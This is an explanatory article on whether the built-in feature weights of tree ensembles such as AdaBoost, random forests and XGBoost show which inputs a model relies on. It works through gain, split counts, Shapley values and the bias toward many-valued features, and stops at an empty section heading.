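# Do feature weights from boosting and other ensemble classifiers show which inputs a model uses?

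## Feature weights, tree ensembles and what "faithful" means

A feature is one input variable of a predictive model, such as a loan applicant's age or income. A feature weight, often called feature importance, is a number for how much that feature matters to the model. Tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees, are popular for data in rows and columns, and the usual software for training them reports a weight for every feature. People sort the features by weight to see what the model relies on. The sorted list is sometimes accurate, but it can mislead because of how the software computes the weights, or because the reader wants to know something that no weight computed from the model can show.

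### Decision trees and two ways to combine them

A decision tree is a flow chart of simple comparisons. Each branching point compares one feature with a threshold, for example income with 30,000, and the case goes left or right depending on the result. Each end point, or leaf, holds a number, and the tree outputs the number in the leaf where the case lands. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, write this formally: a node v carries a feature q and a threshold t, and a case x goes to the left child if x_q < t and to the right child otherwise. The output of an ensemble is then the sum of the outputs of its trees. (An average is the same thing with every leaf value divided by the number of trees.)

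The training algorithm grows a tree from the top. It tries many comparisons on the training data and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, which is called a split. For loans, this puts most of the defaulters on one side. The algorithm then repeats the search within each of the two groups. The search is greedy, meaning that the algorithm takes the best split available at each step and never checks whether a slightly worse one would have led to a better tree. If two features separate the outcomes almost equally well, a small change in the data can decide which one the algorithm uses, and all the splits below depend on that choice.

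A single deep tree tends to fit the quirks of its training data, so practitioners combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree separately on its own random sample of the rows, considers only a random subset of the features at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. Boosting trains the trees in sequence, often for hundreds of rounds. Each later tree fits the errors left by the trees before it, and the model adds up the outputs of all the trees. XGBoost, a library that comes up often in work on feature weights, uses boosting.

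### Who acts on the weights

A global weight covers a whole dataset, while a local weight covers a single prediction. For a lender, the global scope can be an entire portfolio of customers, as *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* notes. A set of local weights for one prediction is called an attribution. Analysts often turn local weights into global ones by averaging their sizes and ignoring their signs, so that a feature's positive and negative weights don't cancel out. Global and local weights can still differ for a particular person. A recent bankruptcy may have a small global weight because few applicants have one, yet it may decide the case of an applicant who does.

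People use feature weights to decide whether to trust a model and how to fix it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer who traces a wrong prediction to a feature the model should have ignored. If the weights are wrong, the clinician trusts the model on the wrong grounds and the developer fixes the wrong thing.

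Lending is the case where the weights most directly reach the public. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act obliges a lender that refuses an application to state its "principal reasons" in a letter, the adverse action notice. With an old-fashioned scorecard the lender could read the reasons off a table of points. A boosted ensemble has no such table, so many lenders compute local weights instead, usually Shapley values. (A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.)

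FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which a US nonprofit developed in discussion with a group of banks, gives the example of an applicant with four features about late card payments. These have Shapley values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, and four other features, including a bankruptcy and high use of existing credit, have 0.1 each. A letter that listed the top four features would give the same reason four times. So the lender groups similar features and adds up their values, which gives late card payments 0.7, high credit use 0.2, and large unsecured balances and the bankruptcy 0.1 each. People decide how to group the features, and their decision changes the reasons the applicant reads. Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, a lending company's account of its own practice, describes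 much the same routine.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the official interpretation of the rule. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored. The lender must name the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the statute and the official interpretation still stand.

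### Three questions that a weight might answer

The automobile example is useful because the rule is so clear about what it wants. It wants to know what the scoring system depended on. Whether people with old cars really do default more often is a separate matter, and the letter does not have to settle it. People who read feature weights are usually after one of three things:

- what this fitted model depends on;
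- what another model, trained on similar data, would depend on;
- what is related to the outcome in the world.

An applicant who was refused a loan needs to know about the fitted model, because that model produced the decision. A bank that retrains every year and wants to describe its lending in general needs to know about the models it might have trained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, draw the same distinction between explaining what a specific model learned and explaining what a class of models learns. A biologist who trains a model to find genes worth testing may not care about the model.

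A feature weight can describe a model accurately even when the feature has no real connection to the outcome. Suppose a lender trains one deep tree on 1,000 past loans, 200 of them unpaid, and forgets to remove the randomly assigned customer number from the table. Every row has a different number, so with enough splits on it the tree can reproduce every past outcome without using another feature. If the tree does this, weights that put the customer number first and give income zero are exactly right about the model, because changing the number may change the prediction, while changing the income has no effect.

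The same weight is useless as a statement about borrowers. A new customer's number is close to that of some unrelated past customer, and the tree predicts that person's outcome. If one new customer in five defaults, the tree is wrong about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), whereas a rule that predicts repayment for everyone is wrong 20% of the time. Testing the tree on loans it has not seen reveals the problem. Retraining does not, because the same procedure could memorise another 1,000 loans with fresh random numbers, and the customer number would again get the highest weight. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) states the general point: when a method is meant to explain the model, a positive weight implies only that the feature is useful to that particular model.

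A feature weight can also credit an input that the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using a US health survey of 25,535 people. The model did not include body mass index, but one version of the Shapley value gave it some credit because it is correlated with features that were included. That weight is wrong about the model, although a doctor might still find it informative about patients.

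Chen and colleagues also compared this version, which shares credit among correlated features, with a stricter one that credits only features the model uses. On a linear model of loan defaults, they took each applicant's highest-ranked features and reset them one by one to the average value. Resetting the features picked by the strict version lowered the predicted risk much further. Then they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and checked which ranking recovered more of the 40. Here the version that shares credit did better. This model was also linear and the drug response was artificial, so I would not assume that either gap would be the same size for boosted trees. Each version did better on one task because the first task tested which features change the model's prediction, while the second tested which genes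 affect the drug response.

Drawing conclusions about the world from a model requires extra assumptions about the data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann, Wright and colleagues, 2024) concludes that importance methods provide information about the process that generated the data only under certain conditions, and that results from different methods mean different things. *Null importance* (2026) attributes many apparent failures of these methods to a mismatch between the scientific question, the process that generated the data and the quantity the algorithm computes.

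### Reliance

What the fitted model depends on is the easiest of the three to check, because a model is a function and anyone who has it can feed it altered inputs. Take a row of data and record the model's output. Replace the value of feature j with the value from another row, picked at random, and leave the rest of the row alone. Record the new output, square the difference, and average over many rows and many replacements. The result is the model's reliance on feature j:

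R_j(f) = E[(f(X) − f(X with feature j redrawn independently))²]

Here f is the fitted model, X is a random row of data and E is the average. In the customer-number example, where the tree outputs 1 for default and 0 for repayment, redrawing the number changes the output 32% of the time, so the reliance on it is 0.32. The reliance on every other feature is zero. In a linear model, where each feature contributes its value times a coefficient β_j, the reliance on a feature is 2β_j² times its variance. Reliance on a feature that hardly varies is therefore small even if its coefficient is large, and the same model can have different reliances in two populations. The formula does not include the true outcome, so reliance cannot be used to distinguish a useful feature from a memorised one.

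Reliance squares each change in the output because increases and decreases could otherwise cancel, and a feature with a large effect could score near zero. Gajewski and colleagues give the same reason for squaring in a closely related measure, the squared prediction gap, which takes one input, adds random noise to a chosen set of features and averages the squared change in the output. Reliance redraws one feature instead of adding noise and averages over the whole dataset, but fixing X at one applicant's row gives a local version.

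When features are correlated, redrawing one independently of the others can create unrealistic inputs, such as a 19-year-old applicant with a 30-year credit history. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that Shapley values computed this way reflect the model's behavior, but the calculation routinely runs the model on combinations of features that never arise in practice.

In an extreme case, two features are exact copies of each other, each with variance 1. One model outputs the first feature and another outputs the average of the two. The models agree on every real row, yet the first has reliances of 2 and 0, and the second has 0.5 and 0.5. Their outputs differ only on rows where the copies disagree, and only the test creates such rows. If each feature were instead redrawn conditionally, so that it stayed consistent with the other, all four reliances would be zero. Independent redrawing is a choice,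 made because it suits a question about how the model's function works.

### Faithful and stable

We call a set of weights faithful if it ranks the features by how much the fitted model relies on them. The definition concerns only the ranking, since different methods report their weights in different units.

Other researchers define "faithful" differently, and their definitions can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight published measures of faithfulness, all for explanations of single predictions. Some check whether the output changes when the features named in the explanation are disturbed, and others check whether those features are enough to keep the output the same. Suppose a model rejects anyone with a bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy passes the second kind of check, because the bankruptcy alone would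 lead to a rejection. It fails the first, because removing the bankruptcy changes nothing while the default remains. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is meant to show. A list of the inputs a model uses is meant to show what the output depends on, so a measure that disturbs the inputs fits it. Reliance is averaged over all applicants, so bankruptcy still counts, because disturbing it changes the output for those with a bankruptcy but no recent default.

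Caraker and colleagues give "faithful" yet another meaning, calling a ranking faithful if it agrees with whatever importance score one has computed for the model, such as its average Shapley values. If that score were the built-in weights of a boosted ensemble, a ranking by those weights would be faithful automatically, whether or not they matched how much the model relies on each input.

Weights are stable if they stay nearly the same when analysts retrain the model on a new sample or with a new random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and it fixes every random choice during training, such as which rows or features a tree can use. To imitate a new sample, analysts resample the data they have by drawing rows at random, usually with replacement, and then retrain the model.

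Weights can be faithful without being stable. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model with two strongly correlated features, annual income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 training runs that differ only in the random seed, Shapley values can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. Each ranking may be correct for the model it came from, but the refusal letter still changes with the seed, even though the applicant and the data are the same.

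Researchers often compare two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Because it summarises the whole list, it can hide the change that a lender would care about. In a ranking of 20 features, swapping the top two lowers Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, only from 1 to about 0.998.

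## How boosting and forests compute their built-in weights

A tree ensemble's built-in weights are a by-product of training. The training algorithm already computes which feature each split uses and how much the split helps, so the library only has to add up these numbers for each feature. This takes almost no extra computation, but the library never runs the finished model on altered inputs to measure its reliance on each feature. Whether the weights are faithful depends on which quantity the library adds up.

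### Votes in AdaBoost

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published AdaBoost, an early boosting method, in 1995. People usually run it on single-split trees, which each output +1 or −1, for example +1 for default and −1 for repayment.

AdaBoost gives every training example a weight, and all the examples start out equal. Round t then has three steps:

1. Train a one-split tree h_t on the weighted examples, and let e_t be the share of the total example weight that falls on its mistakes.
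2. Give the tree the vote α_t = ½ ln((1 − e_t)/e_t).
3. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by exp(α_t) and of each correctly classified one by exp(−α_t), then rescale so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose there are ten examples and the first tree gets two of them wrong. Then e_1 is 0.2 and the tree's vote is ½ ln 4, about 0.69. The weights of the two misclassified examples double and the other eight weights halve, so after rescaling, the two misclassified examples weigh 0.25 each and the others 0.0625 each. Those two examples now make up half of the total weight, so the next tree can't do well unless it gets at least one of them right. A tree that is wrong on 40% of the weight gets a vote of only 0.20, and a tree no better than a coin flip gets zero.

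The finished model adds up the votes, F(x) = Σ α_t h_t(x), and predicts the class that matches the sign of F. An obvious feature weight is the share of all the votes that belongs to trees splitting on feature j:

W_j = (sum of |α_t| over the trees that split on j) / (sum of |α_t| over all trees)

Aslam (2010), in *Margins and Feature Analysis*, examines this weight. The Python library scikit-learn arrives at the same number by another route. Its AdaBoost module, *weight boosting*, takes the feature importances of each tree and averages them in proportion to the trees' votes. A tree with one split gives its only feature an importance of 1, so the average is simply that feature's share of the votes. (The votes in the code are twice as large as the α_t above, but the factor of two cancels in the share.)

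W_j can mislead because it adds up the sizes of the votes and ignores their directions. For example, two trees might split on a feature x that is spread evenly between −1 and 1, each with the same vote α. The first outputs +1 when x is above 0 and −1 otherwise. The second outputs −1 when x is above 0.1 and +1 otherwise. Their votes cancel when x is below 0 or above 0.1. They agree only between 0 and 0.1, where their votes add up to 2α.

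If we add a third tree, also with vote α, that splits an independent feature z in the middle, x gets two thirds of the total weight and z gets one third. But x has no effect on 95% of the rows, and it changes the predicted class only for rows in the narrow band where z votes −1, which are 2.5% of all rows. Measured on the summed votes F, reliance is 0.38α² for x and 2α² for z. The model therefore relies on z about five times as much as on x, even though W_j ranks x first.

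AdaBoost naturally produces pairs like this. A one-split tree can't pick out a middle range of a feature, so AdaBoost has to build the range from two opposed splits. It would be a coincidence if their votes were exactly equal, but outside the range the smaller vote still cancels an amount of the larger one equal to most or all of its own size. W_j counts both votes in full.

### A score based on the margin

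Aslam suggests an alternative that does take direction into account. The margin of an example is its true label, +1 or −1, times F(x), divided by the sum of all the |α_t|. It is 1 if every tree votes for the right class, −1 if every tree votes for the wrong one, and positive whenever the model is right. One can also compute a margin for feature j alone, using only the trees that split on j. Aslam proves that

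margin(x) = Σ_j W_j · margin_j(x)

The proof is one line of algebra, since the sum of votes in the numerator of W_j cancels the same sum in the denominator of margin_j. Aslam takes the result as some justification for W_j, because each feature's own margin is multiplied by W_j in the total. But a feature with a large W_j adds little to the total if its own margin is small. Aslam therefore suggests that a better indicator is the feature's share of the average margin, which is W_j times the average of margin_j, divided by the average margin.

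In the example with three trees, suppose that every row in the band has true class +1, and that z votes correctly on 80% of the rows. The average margin of x alone is 0.05, because its votes cancel outside the band. The average margin of z alone is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Multiplying these margins by the weights of two thirds and one third gives contributions of 0.033 and 0.2, so x gets 14% of the average margin and z gets 86%, which is now the right order.

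The margin share depends on the true labels, so it shows which features help the model to be right on the training data, not how much the model relies on each one. If z voted correctly on only half of the rows, its share of the margin would be zero, although it would still decide most of the predictions. This can happen because AdaBoost picks its later trees for their accuracy on the reweighted examples rather than the original ones.

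With one-split trees, there is also little need for a substitute for reliance, because you can compute reliance directly from the list of trees. Each tree uses one feature, so F is a sum of functions F_j, one per feature, and the reliance of F on feature j is twice the variance of F_j. This doesn't work with deeper trees, because a single tree can combine several features.

### Impurity decrease in forests

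Random forests grow deep trees and weight them equally, so there are no separate vote weights to add up. Instead, the library adds up how much each split improved the fit. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (Zhou and Hooker, 2020) sets out the calculation, which starts from the impurity I(m) of a node m, a measure of how mixed the outcomes of the node's training rows are. For a numerical outcome, the impurity is usually the mean squared distance from the node's average. For classes, it is often the Gini index, 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of class k in the node. The Gini index is zero if all the rows belong to one class.

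A split sends the rows of node m to a left child l and a right child r. Its impurity decrease is

Δ(m) = (n_m/n) I(m) − (n_l/n) I(l) − (n_r/n) I(r)

where n_m, n_l and n_r are the numbers of training rows in the three nodes and n is the number in the whole tree. The gain of feature j in one tree is the sum of Δ(m) over all the nodes that split on j, and its gain in the forest is the average over the trees. In forests, gain also goes by the name mean decrease in impurity.

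Suppose a tree starts with 100 loans, 20 of them unpaid. The Gini index is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. A split on income divides the loans into two halves, with 18 unpaid loans in one and 2 in the other. The Gini indices of the halves are 0.461 and 0.077, which average 0.269, so income's gain is 0.051. The same split at a node with a tenth of the rows would add a tenth as much. The gains across a whole tree add up to the total drop in impurity from the root to the leaves, so each feature's gain is its share of that total.

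A split can lower impurity without changing the prediction. In the example, most of the loans in each half were repaid, so a one-split classification tree would output "repayment" on both sides. If it were the first tree in scikit-learn's AdaBoost, it would be wrong on 20% of the examples and get a substantial vote. All of that vote would be credited to income, even though changing an applicant's income could not change the tree's output.

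### Gain in XGBoost, and counting splits

Boosting libraries such as XGBoost use a version of the same idea that works for many kinds of error. Before growing a new tree, the library computes two numbers for each training row: g_i, the slope of the error with respect to the current prediction, and h_i, the rate at which that slope changes. For half the squared error, g_i is the prediction minus the outcome and h_i is 1. Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees in the Presence*, writes the gain of a split, in slightly different notation, as

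G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)

Here G and H are the sums of g_i and h_i over the rows in the node, and the subscripts L and R mark the sums for its left and right children. The number λ penalizes large leaf values and is 1 by default in XGBoost. With squared error and no penalty, the formula gives n times the impurity decrease, so both rank a tree's splits the same way. The penalty shrinks the gain of splits that create very small groups, but hardly affects groups of thousands of rows.

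Sun also proves an identity that makes gain easier to interpret. One can follow a prediction down a tree and credit each change in the node's value to the feature whose split caused it. Multiplying a feature's credit on each training row by the error left on that row before the tree, adding up the products, and dividing by the learning rate (the factor by which boosting scales down each new tree) gives the feature's total gain in that tree. So a feature's gain, like its margin share, is higher when the feature moves predictions towards the right answer on the training data.

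The crudest weight is the split count, the number of times the trees split on a feature. It is meant to show which features are informative, since the algorithm chooses informative splits. But a split at the root that affects every row counts the same as a split near the leaves that affects ten. The count also favours features with many distinct values, because they offer more places to split.

### What the libraries report by default

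People who read "the feature importances" of an ensemble often don't know which of these measures they are looking at. Scikit-learn's guide *Feature importances with a forest of trees* uses mean decrease in impurity for random forests, and Zhou and Hooker list the library's standard gradient boosting models as using the same measure. AdaBoost uses the vote-weighted version described above. According to the release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), the default setting for those gradient boosting models used to compute impurity values on the wrong scale, which led to unexpected trees in some cases. A model retrained after the update may therefore have different weights even on the same data.

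XGBoost's built-in weights depend on the interface and option the user chooses. According to its *Python API Reference*, get_score returns the split count by default, an option the library confusingly calls "weight". The "gain" option returns the average gain per split, and "total_gain" returns the sum. The scikit-learn-style attribute feature_importances_ defaults to the average gain, according to *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python*, a tutorial by the software company MLJAR. For the R version, XGBoost's *Feature importance* page describes a table of each feature's share of the total gain and share of the splits. The documentation for LightGBM, another popular boosting library, lists the split count as the default and total gain as the alternative.

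These choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model splits once on bankruptcy, with a gain of 100, and 50 times on income, with a gain of 20 each time. Bankruptcy ranks first by average gain (100 to 20), but income ranks first by total gain (1,000 to 100) and by split count (50 to 1). Two analysts using default settings could load the same XGBoost model and disagree about its most important feature because one read feature_importances_ and the other called get_score.

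### Fever and cough

Total gain is the most defensible of these weights because it reflects both how often the model uses a feature and how much each split helps. But it can rank features wrongly even with unlimited data, uncorrelated features and a model that fits perfectly. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two small trees that predict the risk of a disease from two symptoms. An earlier version, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), measures gain as the reduction in mean squared error, the measure also used below.

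Model A predicts 80 if a patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so it predicts 90 for both symptoms, 10 for cough alone and 0 for the rest. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common among the patients, and for each model the true outcomes equal its predictions.

The tree for model A splits on fever first. Before the split, the average outcome is 20 and the mean squared error around it is (3 × 20² + 60²)/4 = 1,200. After the split, the patients without fever all have the outcome 0, so their error is 0. Those with fever have outcomes of 0 or 80, with an average of 40 and an error of 1,600. They are half of the patients, so the overall error is now 800 and fever's gain is 400. Splitting the fever group on cough removes the remaining 800, which is cough's gain.

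The tree for model B splits on cough first. Before the split, the average outcome is 25 and the error is 1,425. After it, the half of patients without a cough all have the outcome 0, so their error is 0. The other half have outcomes of 10 or 90, with an error of 1,600. The overall error therefore falls to 800, and cough is credited with the reduction of 625. The split on fever then removes the remaining 800.

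Redrawing a symptom at random changes it half of the time. In model A, a change in fever moves the output by 80 if the patient has a cough and by 0 otherwise, so the reliance on fever is ½ × ½ × 80² = 1,600. By symmetry, the reliance on cough is also 1,600. In model B, the reliance on fever is still 1,600, but a change in cough moves the output by 90 for patients with fever and by 10 for those without, so the reliance on cough is ½ × (90² + 10²)/2 = 2,050.

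| Model | Feature | Splits | Gain | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fever first) | Fever | 1 | 400 | 1,600 |
| A (fever first) | Cough | 2 | 800 | 1,600 |
| B (cough first) | Fever | 2 | 800 | 1,600 |
| B (cough first) | Cough | 1 | 625 | 2,050 |

Model B relies on cough more than model A does, but cough's gain falls from 800 in A to 625 in B. Lundberg and colleagues call a method inconsistent if this can happen, so this one example proves that gain is inconsistent. Gain also wrongly ranks fever ahead of cough within model B. Split count has both problems too. (The feature lower in each tree has two splits because the tree also splits the branch where the outcome is always 0. Lundberg and colleagues explain that they rounded away tiny differences there.) Permutation importance and average Shapley values both rank cough first in model B.

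The same problem affects local weights that follow the path of a single prediction through a tree. The Saabas method, for example, credits each change in the average output along the path to the feature used in that split. For a patient with both symptoms, the average in model A rises from 20 to 40 after the split on fever and to 80 after the split on cough, so cough gets 40. In model B, the average rises from 25 to 50 after the split on cough and to 90 after the split on fever, so cough gets only 25.

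### Why the order of the splits matters

In model A, the error of 1,200 has three equal parts. Knowing only whether a patient has a fever removes 400, and knowing only whether the patient has a cough also removes 400. The last 400 is the interaction, which the tree can remove only by using both symptoms. Because the tree splits on fever first, fever is credited with 400 and cough with the remaining 800, which includes the whole interaction.

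Model B has the same interaction of 400 and the same separate effect of fever, but the separate effect of cough is now 625. The greedy search splits on cough first because its separate effect is larger, so the interaction counts toward fever's gain. A tree that split on fever first would make exactly the same predictions, but the gains would be 400 for fever and 1,025 for cough. Gain therefore depends on how the tree arrives at its predictions. Reliance depends only on the predictions, and it counts the interaction for both features because changing either symptom can switch the interaction on or off.

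With two independent yes/no features, the greedy search starts with the one that has the larger separate effect, which is also the one the model relies on more. Gain then ranks the two in the wrong order whenever the interaction is larger than the gap between their separate effects. In model B, the interaction is 400 and the gap is 225. The extra risk from a cough is 10 points, and it would have to be more than about 16.6 for gain to put cough first.

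The order of splits doesn't matter when features don't interact. Suppose the outcome is a sum of separate effects of independent features, and a tree fits it exactly. Splits on one feature then leave the variation due to the others unchanged, so each feature's total gain equals the variance of its own effect. This is half of the model's reliance on that feature, so gain is proportional to reliance.

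Combining many trees helps only if the trees differ in their order of splits. If a forest considers one randomly chosen feature at each split, about half of its trees for model B will start with fever and half with cough. The average gains are then 825 for cough and 600 for fever, which is the right order. Boosting with every feature available does not vary the order of splits. If the learning rate is 0.1, the first tree removes a tenth of each patient's error (ignoring the penalty λ) and leaves the same pattern of errors at nine tenths of its size. Each later tree therefore makes the same splits in the same order. Both gains shrink by the same proportion each round, so after hundreds of rounds the ratio of fever's gain to cough's is still 800 to 625.

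## Why features with many distinct values get too much weight

Fever and cough each take two values, so a tree can split either of them in only one way. Most datasets also contain features such as age, income or postcode, which a tree can split in hundreds of ways. Gain gives these features too much weight, even when they have nothing to do with the outcome.

### Luck in choosing a split

Splitting on a useless feature nearly always lowers the impurity of the training rows a little, because two groups of rows rarely have exactly the same average outcome. Dividing 100 rows into two groups at random removes 1/99 of the variance on average. A yes/no feature can be split only one way, but a continuous feature can be split 99 ways, and the training algorithm keeps the best split, which typically removes several times as much variance. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random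 forest variable importance measures*, compare this to running many statistical tests, some of which will look significant by chance.

Features with unordered categories can offer even more splits, because any group of categories can go to the left. K categories allow 2^(K−1) − 1 splits: 1 for two categories, 7 for four and 524,287 for twenty. Some libraries sort the categories by their average outcome and try only K − 1 splits. This finds the same best split in less time, so the feature is still just as likely to look useful by chance.

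The library then computes gain on the same rows that the algorithm used to choose the split. Zhou and Hooker liken this to judging a model by its training error. An impurity decrease on the training rows is never negative, so decreases that occur by chance add up instead of canceling out.

A yes/no feature also runs out of splits, because after one split on it, all the rows in each branch have the same value. A tree can keep splitting on a continuous feature until every leaf is pure. Li and Melikechi (2026) prove in *Just add noise* that this inflates the continuous feature's gain in fully grown trees. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a continuous feature, a yes/no feature and random noise, each with variance 1. The yes/no feature gets a gain of 1, but the continuous feature gets 2 because all the splits that fit the noise are on it. As the dataset grows, the yes/no feature's share of the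 total gain approaches one third and the continuous feature's approaches two thirds, so collecting more rows doesn't correct the imbalance.

### An experiment with five useless features

Strobl and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets of 120 rows each and trained random forests on each dataset. Each dataset had five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A coin flip decided the outcome, so none of the features had any connection to it. A fair weight would have had the same average for all five.

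The split count rose with the number of categories. Gain was even more biased, and strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category feature informative, so that the outcome was positive for 30% of the rows in one category and 70% in the other. Its average gain rose only slightly, and the feature still didn't stand out from the useless ones.

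Permutation importance did better. For each tree, the software shuffled a feature among the out-of-bag rows (those missing from that tree's random sample). The average importance was close to zero for all five useless features, but its spread grew with the number of categories. The trees use many-valued features more often and nearer the root, so shuffling them can change more predictions, for better or worse. A useless feature can therefore rank first by chance in a single forest. Permutation importance ranked the informative feature first in 93% of runs with a strong signal, but in only 19% with a weak one (45% against 55%), which is no better than picking one of the five features at random.

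Some of the bias comes from the way forests sample rows. Each tree usually trains on a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement, so some rows repeat and others are left out. This exaggerates chance patterns, as Strobl and colleagues showed by running chi-squared tests of independence before and after resampling. For a useless feature with K categories and a yes/no outcome, the test statistic averages K − 1 in large samples, and bootstrapping roughly doubles that average. With two categories it rises from 1 to 2, which is unremarkable, but with twenty it rises from 19 to 38, a value that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A larger dataset doesn't reduce this effect, because the bootstrap sample grows with it.

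Drawing 63.2% of the rows without replacement removed this effect, but the improvement was visible only in forests that also chose their splits without bias. In ordinary forests, luck in choosing the splits mattered much more, so the sampling method made little difference.

### Why deep trees are worse

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, give an upper bound on the total gain of all the noise features, meaning those that are independent of the outcome. Take all possible trees with at least m rows in each leaf and a depth of at most d, and let G be the largest total that noise features get in any of them. Then

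E[G] ≤ C · d · log(np) / m

where n is the number of rows, p is the number of features and C is a constant. The proof treats each node as a box in the space of features. There are at most about (np)^d boxes that contain different sets of rows, and the chance of a large, lucky impurity decrease in any one box falls exponentially with the number of rows in it. Searching more boxes therefore adds only a logarithm to the bound, while larger leaves shrink it in proportion. The theorem assumes that the noise features are independent of each other and of the informative ones. It also doesn't cover bootstrap samples, because these repeat rows.

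The bias is worst when trees grow until each leaf is pure, as they often do in forests. If none of the features is informative, the gains in such a tree still add up to the entire variance of the outcome, and all of it is credited to noise features. Li and colleagues suggest growing shallower trees or counting only the splits near the top. They expect noise features to get very little gain from nodes with more than about √n rows.

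Zhou and Hooker tested the effect of tree depth on data with 1,000 rows and ten features. Only one feature, which had yes/no values, was informative, and its effect was weak. When the forest's trees had depth 3, this feature ranked about fourth by gain on average, but at depth 10 it ranked last in all 100 repetitions.

### Boosting has the same problem

Boosting usually uses shallow trees, but it trains many of them, and each one is another chance to split on noise. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (Adler and Painsky, 2022) repeated the experiment using 100 trees of depth 3 and 6,000 rows, with one continuous feature and four categorical ones that had 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. When no feature was informative, the two features with 50 and 100 categories together got almost 90% of the total gain, both in a standard boosting implementation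 and in LightGBM.

Adler and Painsky then made the ten-category feature informative, with a positive outcome for 70% of the rows in half of its categories and 30% in the rest. Its share of the gain was only 37% in the standard implementation and 42% in LightGBM, but 91% in CatBoost, a boosting library that converts categories to numbers in a way designed to limit overfitting. The size of the bias therefore depends on the software. They did not test XGBoost, because giving every category its own yes/no column would have taken too long on their data.

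### Scoring the splits on held-out rows

The most direct correction keeps the model and changes only the rows used for scoring. In a forest, each tree already has its out-of-bag rows for this purpose. For classification, Zhou and Hooker replace the Gini index of a node with

H′ = 1 − Σ p_k p′_k

where p_k is the share of class k among the node's training rows and p′_k is its share among the held-out rows. They then compute the impurity decrease as usual.

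Suppose half of the loans in a node are unpaid, and a split on a useless feature happens to produce two equal groups with 60% and 40% unpaid. The ordinary Gini index falls from 0.5 to 0.48, so the feature gets 0.02 of credit. If half of the held-out loans on each side are unpaid, H′ is 0.5 before and after the split, and the feature gets no credit. If the held-out loans showed the opposite pattern, with 40% and 60% unpaid, the feature would get −0.02. A useless feature can therefore lose credit as well as gain it, and Zhou and Hooker prove that its expected weight is zero.

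For numerical outcomes, Zhou and Hooker measure how much each split reduces the squared error on the held-out rows, using the averages from the training rows as predictions. A split on a useless feature increases this error, on average by exactly as much as it reduces the training error. They therefore add the two changes, which again gives useless features an expected weight of zero.

Recomputing the ordinary Gini index on held-out rows doesn't remove the bias, because that decrease can't be negative either. In a simulation with deep classification trees, Li and colleagues measured how often each method gives a random informative feature a higher weight than a random useless one (the AUC, where 0.5 means a random order). The AUC was 0.12 for gain, 0.18 for the Gini index recomputed on held-out rows, and 0.72 for Zhou and Hooker's correction. Li and colleagues' own correction scored 0.76.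 It multiplies the credit a feature receives along each held-out row's path by that row's outcome, then averages the products.

The correction can change a ranking a lot on real data. Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to a census dataset for predicting income. Gain ranked the random column third of 14 features, while its corrected weight was close to zero.

Using held-out rows to prepare the data can make even permutation importance too high for features with many categories. *ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in the R package ranger that sorts each feature's categories by outcome before training, using the full dataset. The out-of-bag rows help determine this order, so a useless feature appears to predict them.

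### Subtracting the gain of shuffled copies

Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, instead estimate how much gain each feature gets by luck:

1. Shuffle the rows once to create a copy of every feature that has the same values but no relation to the outcome.
2. Grow the forest, and let each split choose from a random selection of original features and copies.
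3. Add up the impurity decreases from splits on the original feature, and subtract those from splits on its copy.

A useless feature and its shuffled copy have the same number of possible splits, so subtracting the copy's gain from the feature's leaves zero on average. On genetic data with 364 people and 380,157 markers, this method took 9 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for ordinary gain and 6 hours for permutation importance. But some of the forest's splits use shuffled copies, which can make its predictions worse. Nembrini and colleagues recommend training a separate forest for prediction. The weights then describe a different model from the one in use.

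ShadowVIMP also uses shuffled copies, but it measures permutation importance. It trains the forest repeatedly and computes a p-value from how often a copy scores as well as the real feature.

### Changing how the trees choose features

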